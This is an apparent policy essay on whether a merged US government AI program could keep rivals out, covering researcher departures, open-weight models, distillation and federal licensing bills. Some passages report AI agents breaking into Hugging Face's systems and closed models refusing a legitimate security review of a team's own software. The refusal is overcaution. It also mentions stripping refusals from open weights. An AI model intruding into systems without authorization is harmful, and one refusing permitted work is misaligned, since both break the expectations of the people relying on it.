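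xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, 19 months after the company was announced. In xAI's published scores, the model matched or beat the best models that OpenAI and Google had released, although OpenAI employees disputed how xAI presented the comparison. By Epoch AI's estimate, training Grok-3 took about forty times as much compute as pre-training Inkling. The difference in chips probably explains more of the gap between xAI and Thinking Machines than any difference in people.

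With $10 billion or more and no obstruction, a new company might therefore reach the frontier in about two years. That estimate rests on one success, xAI, and other companies have been less lucky. Inflection, founded in 2022, raised roughly $1.5 billion and trained a model large enough for Epoch's list, but Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024. xAI also had advantages that a company founded after a merger would lack. It could buy as many chips as Nvidia could supply, nobody in the US government was trying to stop it, and Musk could raise billions on his reputation. A company founded after the merger would have a larger pool of experienced people to hire from, but the program might move the frontier further while the company was being built.

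### What researchers can take with them

Departing researchers take a good deal of useful knowledge with them, even if they copy no files. They know how to mix training data, how to tell when a long run is about to go wrong, and which reinforcement-learning tasks improve a model. Their knowledge of what fails may be worth more, because companies seldom publish failed experiments. Epoch AI has estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than to the final training of released models. A researcher who remembers which experiments failed can save a new company much of that expense.

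Experienced engineers can also rebuild their tools quickly. Infobae reports that Discovery Loop's team wrote its own version-control system, distributed file system, server scheduler and programming tool in its first days. Dean and his co-founder Sanjay Ghemawat had designed similar systems at Google. Dean claims each team member is at least ten times as productive as people at other organizations he knows. The company has published no data to support this, but a small team needs fewer recruits if AI agents do part of the work.

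Departing researchers would leave behind the chips, training code, prepared datasets and, barring theft, the model weights. The chips have no ready substitute, but losing the weights sets a team back less than it once did because open-weight models can partly replace them. Thinking Machines, for example, used Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi 2.5 to help generate some of Inkling's early post-training data, according to The Indian Express.

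At present, people are arguably scarcer than chips. AMI Labs had 12 employees when investors valued it at $3.5 billion, according to DT Next's *Meta's former AI chief's startup valued at $3.5 bn*. The investors were paying for LeCun and his colleagues, since the company had almost nothing else, and a startup can use money raised on a famous name to buy computing time. A merger would reverse this by releasing a group of experienced researchers and, if the government also controlled the large data centers, leaving them with little computing power for training models. Their knowledge would also lose value, perhaps within a year or two, as the program's methods advanced.

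### Holding on to people and methods

Since 1872, California has refused to enforce non-compete clauses, in which employees promise not to work for a rival after leaving. Since January 2024, the ban has also covered contracts that employees signed in other states. Under one exception, an owner who sells a business may agree not to compete with the buyer, so the government could ask this of founders and other large shareholders when it bought them out. It probably could not extend the exception to every employee with a few shares, because California courts have rejected token share sales that employers arranged for this purpose. Congress could override the state ban. Britain restricts non-competes less, and Google DeepMind has reportedly held some London staff to non-competes of up to a year.

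Trade-secret law applies even to people who never signed a non-compete, but it works best against those who copy files. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade-secret theft for taking confidential documents about the company's AI infrastructure. A researcher who copies nothing is much harder to stop, because the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act does not let a judge bar someone from a new job merely because of what that person knows, and California courts reject the argument that a former employee will inevitably disclose secrets. Knowledge that a method failed can legally be a trade secret, but an owner would struggle to prove that a rival used it when the only evidence is that the rival didn't try the method.

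Retention pay avoids these legal problems. Paying 1,000 key people $10 million each per year would cost $10 billion a year, which is large for a payroll but small compared with the cost of the program's data centers. The program could defer much of the pay so that people who left early would forfeit it. Since January 2026, California has restricted contracts that require departing employees to repay money, so deferring pay would be legally safer than trying to recover it later. Money would do little to retain people who objected to military work, and it would not help the program keep people who could not get security clearances.

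Government secrecy agreements go further than private contracts. People with access to classified information sign a lifelong promise not to disclose it, and some must submit their writing for prepublication review by officials. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had not submitted, even though the government did not claim it contained classified information. Free-speech law still limits these agreements, but an employee who used classified training methods at a startup would have to reveal them to colleagues without security clearances, which can be a crime.

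Classification would be hard to apply to researchers who refuse to join, because they would never sign a secrecy agreement and everything they know would date from before the merger. Under the 2009 executive order on classification, officials may classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produced for it. Buying the companies might bring their unpublished methods under that rule, but that alone would not bind a former employee who had already left and remembered them. The Atomic Energy Act treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret no matter who produces it. No equivalent law covers AI, though export rules may restrict what a researcher can tell foreign colleagues.

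Invention secrecy orders also apply to private work. Under a 1951 law, the Patent Office can order an applicant to keep an invention secret if a defense agency finds that publication would harm national security. The order lasts a year, the government can renew it, and the inventor can claim compensation. About 6,000 orders have been in force in recent years. But the procedure starts with a patent application, which a company does not have to file if it keeps its training methods as trade secrets.

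### Would they matter without compute?

Supporters of a merger could reply that this matters little, because researchers without large amounts of compute cannot rival the program. The case of Safe Superintelligence lends them some support. Its founder, Ilya Sutskever, was as accomplished as any in the field, and it used Google's AI chips, yet it had shown no product or public demonstration after two years, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026). Sutskever says that progress now depends more on new ideas than on scale. But in July 2026 he made a deal with Nvidia that the companies expect to increase his laboratory's compute tenfold, as The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* reports.

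The deal also shows the weakness of the reply, because good researchers don't stay without compute for long. Reflection signed billion-dollar agreements with SpaceX and the cloud company Nebius, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia-backed start-up Reflection unveils open AI model to rival China offerings* (2026). Ineffable obtained Nvidia's newest chips through Google Cloud. The reply holds only if the government can make such suppliers, including Amsterdam-based Nebius, turn these customers away. The government would also have to block smaller and smaller orders as compute needs fell.

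A team that never had more than a few dozen chips could still reduce the program's lead by publishing its research. *Attention Is All You Need*, a 2017 paper by eight authors, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They trained their largest version in three and a half days on eight chips. If an outside group published an improvement of similar importance, any foreign developer with a large data center could use it before the program had decided whether to adopt it.

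## What could outsiders build from open-weight models?

A team that cannot afford to pre-train a model can download one that another developer has already trained. Developers of open-weight models publish the finished weights, usually on the model-hosting website Hugging Face, and anyone can copy them. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion weights. At one byte per weight, it takes up about a terabyte, so it fits on an ordinary hard drive and can run on one or two servers with eight recent chips each.

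A merger could not undo the release of a model's weights. The government could order Hugging Face, an American company, to delete a model, but Chinese sites host many of the same files, and private copies would remain. In 2023 somebody leaked Meta's first Llama model on a file-sharing network about a week after Meta began giving the weights to approved researchers. Meta sent takedown notices, but the copies kept circulating.

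A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor users, block them or withdraw the model. It permanently loses those options when it publishes the weights, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Anyone who has the weights can also train the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

### Adding training to someone else's model

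Cursor, an American company that makes a programming tool, built its own product from the open model Kimi K2.5. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company chose Kimi after comparing several open models on coding knowledge and on how well they predicted Cursor's own code. Cursor then continued the pre-training on data that was mostly code, and used reinforcement learning on programming tasks in imitations of real Cursor sessions. For the next version, described in *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the company started from the same Kimi weights and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks.

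Cursor attributes 85% of Composer 2.5's compute to its own training. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* divides the rest equally between Moonshot's original Kimi K2 and its upgrade to K2.5. Epoch AI's compute estimates for the two Moonshot models fit that split, so they give a rough size for each stage. The costs below assume the same chip speed and rental price as the earlier 10^26 FLOP example.

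| Stage | Developer | Share of compute | Approximate FLOP | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 7.5% | 3.0 × 10^24 | $4 million |
| Upgrade to Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 7.5% | 2.8 × 10^24 | $4 million |
| Composer 2.5 | Cursor | 85% | 3.3 × 10^25 | $46 million |

Cursor probably spent more than this, because reinforcement learning tends to use chips less efficiently than pre-training. Downloading Moonshot's model saved Cursor only about $8 million of final training, much less than it went on to spend. Cursor saved more by not having to repeat Moonshot's experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs.

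By Cursor's figures, Composer 2.5 scored 69.3% on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at the command line. That is almost the same as Anthropic's Opus 4.7 but well below the 82.7% of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a second public programming test, it came within two percentage points of both. Cursor specialized the model in programming, so these results don't show how well it does other kinds of work. Training used about 4 × 10^25 FLOP across all stages. That is below the states' threshold of 10^26 whether or not Moonshot's share counts, so Composer 2.5 would not make Cursor a frontier developer.

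A smaller improvement can cost far less. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes how the American startup Prime Intellect further trained a mid-sized base model from Z.ai on at most 512 Nvidia H200 chips. At $2 an hour each, 512 chips cost about $25,000 a day. The resulting model scored 69.3% on a programming benchmark, 8 points above Z.ai's own finished version of the same base model. Prime Intellect published the model's weights, training software and practice tasks, so other teams can copy the method as well as the model.

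Open weights may be less useful to a company that wants to overtake the leaders. Cursor is training a larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), using ten times as much total compute as Composer 2.5. That would be about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, so a compute threshold that missed Composer 2.5 could cover its successor.

### How far open models trail

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months from 1 January to 28 May 2026. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. Epoch compares models using its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day in the 2026 period, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. To account for uncertainty in the scores,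 Epoch recalculated the index many times from resampled benchmark results. It counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations.

The 5% rule favors open models. When Epoch AI required an open model to score higher outright, the lag rose to six months. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

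AISI tested cyber skills directly in a study published in July 2026 and estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It estimated the lag by finding earlier closed models that had performed about as well. The tests included 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, with five attempts at each. AISI also ran the models on simulated company networks, including one where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It considers the network results weaker evidence because it has few such networks and they contain no active defenders.

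The choice of test matters a great deal. The table shows four results for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. One is from *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) provides another, using an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
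|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Overall capability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Simulated network attacks (AISI) | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

Public benchmarks probably make open models look better than they are, because developers can see the questions and train toward them, deliberately or by accident. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on a public software-engineering benchmark, but on a private one that involves rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks more broadly and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run open models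 through hosting companies whose versions perform worse.

More recent tests suggest that open models still lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that GLM-5.3, the best open model on its cyber index, was six to seven months behind. On a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, open models trailed by about seven months. But an outsider can win customers without matching the best model. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) consider GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 capable of many of the programming tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth.

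All these figures measure the backward-looking lag, which is the age of the closed model that an open one now equals. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this from the forward-looking lag, the time an open model will need to reach today's frontier. The forward-looking lag bears more directly on how long a merged program could pause without losing its lead, but it is a forecast that depends on the compute and methods outsiders will have.

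### Who publishes the weights

The strongest open-weight models of late 2026 come from the Chinese companies Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, an electronics maker that released MiMo-V2.6-Pro in September. A merged US program could not absorb any of them. Chinese companies might still release fewer open models. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba, long a major publisher of open models, has been leaning toward closed ones.

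American releases come from a more varied group. Meta published Muse Glimmer in August but kept its larger Muse Spark model closed. OpenAI and Google have also published smaller models. The merged program would take over decisions about future releases from all three companies. Nvidia, Reflection AI and the nonprofit Seattle research institute Ai2 would remain outside a merger of the five best-known laboratories. They are subject to American law, so the government could absorb them or restrict what they publish. Mistral, which is based in France, also publishes weights.

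### Distillation

Outsiders can also learn from models whose weights they don't have. Distillation originally meant training a "student" model to reproduce the probabilities that a stronger "teacher" model assigns to each possible next token. Companies that sell access to a closed model generally don't reveal all those probabilities, so outsiders send it many questions and train on the written answers as they would on any other text. These answers can include worked solutions and computer code, which are much better training material than most of the internet.

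DeepSeek showed how well distillation works by training smaller models on the outputs of its reasoning model, R1. According to Epoch AI, R1 scored 79.8% on a difficult mathematics competition, and a distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6%. One with 1.5 billion weights scored only 28.9%, so a small model can learn only part of what a large one can do. Distilling R1 took about 4 billion tokens, far fewer than the trillions used in pre-training.

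How far Chinese developers rely on American models is much less certain. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax might have obtained 100 billion tokens this way. According to Fast Company Middle East, Google has complained that one user prompted Gemini more than 100,000 times to extract its reasoning. Anthropic and Google both have a commercial interest in the matter. Their records can show that somebody collected answers on a large scale, but not how much those answers improved a rival's model.

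A copied model might also have characteristic weaknesses. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 and found it better than GLM-5.2 at cyberattacks but far behind the leading American models, particularly on the hardest exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may explain the gap. It could if Moonshot had trained on answers from models that refuse such work, but the test results alone cannot show that this happened.

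### If the program stopped selling access and publishing research

A merged program could cut outsiders off from American models' outputs and from most American frontier research. Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI on competition between developers is the best available basis for estimating the effect. Ho notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and asks how developers with so much less compute stay within months of the frontier.

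Ho's answer is partly that open developers can copy the leaders' ideas. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4, but DeepSeek released R1 only four months after OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model. R1 did not fully catch up, but it probably took much less compute, and OpenAI had published little about how o1 worked. Ho still doubts that copying makes up for a tenfold difference in compute, because the copier has to work out the method and then spend months training while the leader moves on. The leaders can also copy ideas from open developers.

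He thinks distillation helps more, perhaps reducing the compute needed several times over, but he calls the evidence patchy and doubts that the saving reaches tenfold. If the saving is threefold, an outsider whose training compute quadrupled every year would need nine or ten months to make up for losing it, or less if its methods also improved. The loss would add about that much to the outsider's lag once, but would not make the lag keep growing.

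Even this may overstate what outsiders would lose. They could go on learning from one another, as Thinking Machines did when it used Kimi's outputs, and developers such as DeepSeek and Prime Intellect publish their methods. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that it trained MAI-Thinking-1 from scratch without distilling other developers' models, and that the model is among the strongest of its size in science and programming. But Microsoft has far more chips than most outsiders, and these test results are its own. If the merged program stopped selling access to its models, it would also leave those customers, and the revenue from them, to outsiders.

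Secrecy could slow open models more than the end of publication would. When OpenAI released o1, other developers learned that its general approach worked, even without the details. A program that kept its models hidden would give them no such signal. It could also use its best models to speed up its own research, an advantage that Ho expects to grow. Open models would therefore probably fall further behind, perhaps by a year or more instead of several months, but they would keep improving. Nobody outside the program could measure the lag, because they couldn't compare open models with the program's hidden ones.

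### Restricting American open releases

The argument for restricting open-weight models is that a mistaken release cannot be undone. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per attack. The developer of a closed model with this ability could block the requests or suspend the account. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, as saying that the industry "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities". He argues that a hospital cannot adapt as quickly as a criminal group, which can change tactics in a week.

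Defenders of open release reply that the same models protect people. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. In *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, writes that closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI refused to complete a security review of his team's own software, so the team used Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Researchers also need weights for some safety work, including part of AISI's. Businesses can run open models without sending data to anyone, and suppliers cannot change or withdraw those models.

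The competition argument for open weights would be stronger after a merger, because open models might be the only alternative to a government monopoly. The safety argument for restricting them would depend on what foreign developers did. As long as the best open weights are Chinese, a ban on weaker American releases would keep little dangerous capability out of circulation. A ban would matter more if American outsiders were about to publish something better than the Chinese models. A narrower rule could allow publication unless tests found specific dangerous abilities, or delay it while defenders used closed models to fix vulnerabilities. Any such rule would have to overcome the argument that publishing weights is protected speech.

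A ban would also make American companies more dependent on Chinese models, which Cursor and Prime Intellect already relied on for their starting weights. To prevent that, the government would have to restrict the use of foreign weights too, which would be hard to police. Cursor did not disclose when it launched Composer 2 that the model came from Kimi K2.5; users worked it out, according to BestHub. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot then confirmed the connection and said Cursor was using Kimi K2.5 under an authorized commercial partnership.

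## Could a federal license keep new private developers out?

Rules about publishing weights apply only after a model is trained, while a training license would require developers to get the government's permission before starting a large run. But a license keeps new companies out only if the government refuses it to applicants who meet every safety standard. Congress once imposed a government monopoly of that kind on nuclear energy and ended it after eight years. None of the main AI proposals in Congress would reserve frontier training for a government program, though one would pause advanced development until a new department had written its rules.

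### How a license to train would work

The law would need a trigger that a company could calculate before the run started. Planned training compute is the obvious choice:

C = n × r × t,

where n is the number of chips, r is the number of operations each chip sustains per second and t is the length of the run in seconds. A startup that planned to use 40,000 chips at 4 × 10^14 operations a second for 90 days would reach about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, so it would need a license under a threshold of 10^26. With 30,000 chips it would stop just short, at 9.3 × 10^25. The law would therefore have to say what happened if the startup later extended the run or added a long phase of reinforcement learning.

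The startup would apply for a license before it began training. It would tell the agency who owned and financed it, which data center it would use, how it would protect the model's weights and what it expected the model could do. Developers can predict a large model's average performance fairly well from smaller training runs, but they are much worse at predicting particular dangerous abilities. The agency would therefore mostly judge the startup's precautions and its record with earlier models.

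License review needs a deadline, and the law has to specify what happens when the agency misses it. If late applications are automatically approved, an understaffed agency will license companies it hasn't reviewed. Automatic refusal would let the agency keep a company out without ever giving a reason.

The conditions on an approved run might require the company to stop at set points, test the unfinished model and send in the results before continuing. The company might also need separate approval to release the model or use it internally. Dario Amodei's proposals of 30 November include risk assessments before training and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. He would also place independent evaluators inside companies, with access similar to an employee's. Such evaluators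 could check that a licensed company's run matched its application, but they would not find a company that had never applied.

The penalty has to be large compared with what a violator could gain. A 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP costs roughly $140 million. A fine of $1 million a day would add $90 million, which a well-financed startup might accept. A fine of $10 million a day would exceed the cost of the run after two weeks. Prison terms may also be needed, because investors can cover fines more easily than they can compensate people for time in prison.

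### Open and reserved licenses

Under an open license, the agency must approve every applicant who meets published standards. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs this way, so it can't reject a safe design on the grounds that the market has enough manufacturers. A rejected applicant learns why and can correct the fault or go to court.

Under a reserved license, only the merged program and its contractors could train above the threshold. Congress could write this restriction into the statute explicitly, or it could set a standard that nobody else could meet. The law might require an applicant to prove a public need that the program did not already serve, as many states require of hospitals that want to expand. Or it might require a security clearance for everyone who worked on the model, which would exclude many of the researchers a startup would want to hire.

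An open license would make a startup slower and more careful, but the startup would still be competing when the program wanted to pause. The license could also reduce racing by making every developer stop for the same tests, so that nobody gained by skipping them, but that benefit doesn't require a merger. A reserved license would remove lawful American rivals. Its supporters would have to defend it as a monopoly, because safety standards alone would not explain why a careful applicant had to be refused.

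### Nuclear energy in 1946 and 1954

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made a new federal agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, the owner of all fissionable material in the country and of every plant that could produce it in quantity. The Act provided for licenses to use atomic energy, but they were of little use while the government owned the fuel. Private companies took part as contractors. General Electric, for example, ran the government's plutonium works at Hanford in Washington state.

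The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own and operate reactors. It directed the Atomic Energy Commission to grant nonexclusive licenses to applicants who served a useful purpose, met its safety standards and shared technical data. Companies under foreign control could not qualify. A company needed a construction permit to build a reactor and then an operating license to run it. The government continued to own the fuel for another ten years, and it never allowed private ownership of nuclear weapons.

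Congress opened nuclear power to private companies partly because the government monopoly had not kept other countries out. The Soviet Union had the bomb, Britain began building a nuclear power station at Calder Hall in 1953, and a small Soviet station started supplying electricity two months before President Eisenhower signed the new act. American officials worried about losing the lead in a civilian industry they expected to be enormous. Manufacturers and utilities wanted to enter it, and the Eisenhower administration preferred private investment to public spending. A reserved AI license would probably face the same pressure sooner, because foreign developers are only months behind the leaders and American businesses already depend on AI.

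The industry did not fill with competitors as soon as it was opened. Insurers would not cover the full cost of a major accident, so in 1957 Congress limited the operators' liability.

The comparison between nuclear technology and software is weakest on what the government controlled. Fissionable material is scarce and cannot be copied. Physics determines roughly how much a bomb needs, so a legal limit on quantity does not go out of date. Model weights are easy to copy, and the compute needed for a given capability falls as methods improve. AI chips also have many ordinary uses, and private companies already own millions of them, whereas in 1946 the government controlled nearly all the country's fissionable material. The closest equivalent to a uranium enrichment plant is a very large data center, so a reserved license would be most effective while frontier training still needed one.

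A court case from the early reactor years also bears on when to review a model. In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electrical Workers* (1961), the Supreme Court let the commission permit construction of a reactor before deciding whether it would be safe to operate. Justice William O. Douglas objected that once a company had invested millions, the momentum would be on its side. An AI law that reviewed models only before release would make this problem worse, because the company would already have paid for the training run and would have working weights that it could use internally or that could be stolen.

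### What the bills would do

The table compares six federal proposals as they stood at the start of December 2026. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will expire, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

| Proposal | License or approval for developers | Tests or audits | Power to stop a model | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A pause, then plans before development and approval before public deployment | Review by a new department | Yes | Bill |
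| National AI Charter Act | A charter for each company, and approval of high-risk systems before release | Government testing | Yes, by refusing approval | Framework |
| FRONTIER Act | None | Independent audits of large developers | Yes, for 45 or 90 days at a time | Bill, under revision |
| AI Kill Switch Act | None | Incident reports | Yes, after an incident | Bill |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | No training license | Energy Department testing | Daily fines for noncompliance | Bill |
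| Senate negotiators' draft | No training license reported | Yes, but negotiators disagree about who should test | Yes, before release | No public text |

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538), from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, comes closest to a license to train, with a compute trigger of 10^25 FLOP. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would pause advanced development until a new cabinet-level agency had set up rules and a review process. Companies would then have to file plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Individuals who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty.

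A threshold of 10^25 would affect companies well behind the leaders, since both Thinking Machines' Inkling and Cursor's Composer 2.5 exceeded it. The permanent ban on superintelligence might also cover less capable systems than the term suggests. Crowell & Moring list the ability to enter secured systems without authorization among the bill's criteria for superintelligence, and OpenAI's agents did that at Hugging Face in July.

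The pause's effect on a merged program would depend mainly on whether it applied to the government. As summarized, the pause would bar any "person or entity" from developing superintelligence, and the summary doesn't mention federal projects. Courts ordinarily presume that "person" in a federal statute excludes the US government, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019), but "entity" could be broader. If the program were exempt, the pause would work like a license reserved for it until the pause ended.

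Representative Pramila Jayapal would license companies instead of training runs. Under her National AI Charter Act, smaller AI companies would need a charter from a new federal authority, and companies worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). They would have to seek approval again every ten years. Most of the well-known spinouts are worth more than $1 billion, so Congress could keep them out by not voting. The framework would also bar a company from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on, which would prevent a startup from building its own data center as xAI did. The framework doesn't yet define "AI company".

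The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would require licenses for auditors but not for developers. It would cover models above 10^26 operations. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), every frontier developer would have to report serious incidents and publish a safety report when it deployed a new model. Annual audits would apply only to developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also need a federally licensed organization to assess them continuously.

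Audits apply only to companies that meet both the revenue and spending thresholds, so Safe Superintelligence could spend its entire $8 billion without facing one, as long as it sold nothing. The U.S. House text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If better methods made a dangerous model possible below 10^26 operations, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

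The Act would let the secretary of commerce suspend a frontier model's development, including training, as well as its release or internal use, if the secretary found that the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and each renewal would need a fresh finding. The order would normally cover modified versions of the model. It would also bind the company's successors, so the owners couldn't escape it by moving the weights to a new firm. Defying it could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

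That power would be poorly suited to protecting a program's lead. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A startup's pressure on the program to hurry would not meet that definition. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so the secretary would struggle to use an emergency order against the program itself.

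Trahan published a revised outline on 19 November. The July version would stop states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for frontier models. The revision would keep stricter state laws in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It also adds audits of AI-assisted AI development. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

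The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a system to slow down or shut down after a serious incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) says the bill covers a system only if its training cost over $100 million in computing and, when the operator sells access, the system earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A new company's first model would not meet the revenue threshold. The bill would also miss a startup that kept its model private, because it covers only systems that companies offer to others.

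Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have been negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. This power would do little to stop an outside developer that used its models only for its own research. An older bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require the Energy Department to test the most powerful models, with fines of at least $1 million a day for noncompliance, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

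The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage, with an outline but not yet a bill. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced the outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). In July, Senator Mark Warner used the same name for a proposal to have a federal standards agency lead model testing.

### The president and the new Congress

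On paper, President Trump's policy rejects licensing. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, asks the National Security Agency to decide which models have cyber abilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government early access to those models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), states that nothing in the section describing this process authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Trump had put off signing a broader version in May, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and others in the industry (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026).

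The clause limits only what officials can do under that section of the order. It doesn't bind Congress and didn't stop the administration from using other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and waited for clearance to release it widely. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without a statute.

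The Center is a left-leaning think tank and a frequent critic of Trump, but the sequence of events supports its description as it applies to releases. Neither company needed permission to train models. The episode suggests that officials could delay an American outsider's products without new legislation, but that the company could still build its next model.

Trump has shown little interest in a formal license. In September he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Roll Call quotes him the following week describing AI as a race the United States must win. A president with that view might accept a merged program that promised to go faster, but would have less reason to sign a law that made every American developer wait.

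Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so if everyone voted, they would need 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. They also disagree about how far to go. Casar wants a ban, while Ted Lieu, who will join the House leadership in January, is drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. Lieu wants his kill switch to pass before January. Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader on 1 December over a rival who had backed a joint committee on AI. An audit law with emergency powers therefore seems much more likely in this period than a license to train, and a reserved license would need a president who supported it.

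### Capture, delay and arbitrary refusal

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules protect established firms. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI once openly advocated licensing for powerful models when it was the leading developer, which makes it reasonable to suspect that motive here. If preparing an application cost $5 million, it would add more than a third to the $14 million cost of a 10^25 FLOP run, but the expense would be negligible for Google.

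Supporters of the FRONTIER Act reply that its spending thresholds let smaller innovators avoid unnecessary paperwork, as one said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. That is a good answer for an audit rule that starts at $1 billion in spending, but a license meant to protect a merged program would have to cover startups too.

After a merger, the regulator would also be captured by the government's own program instead of a private firm, and a federal agency would decide whether to admit the program's competitors. The Atomic Energy Commission had a related conflict, since it both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. Critics thought this made the commission too lenient toward applicants, and in 1974 Congress moved regulation to a separate agency. An AI regulator tied to the program would instead be biased toward being too strict with applicants. Separating the two would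 help, but both would still answer to a Congress and a president who had committed a great deal of money and prestige to the program.

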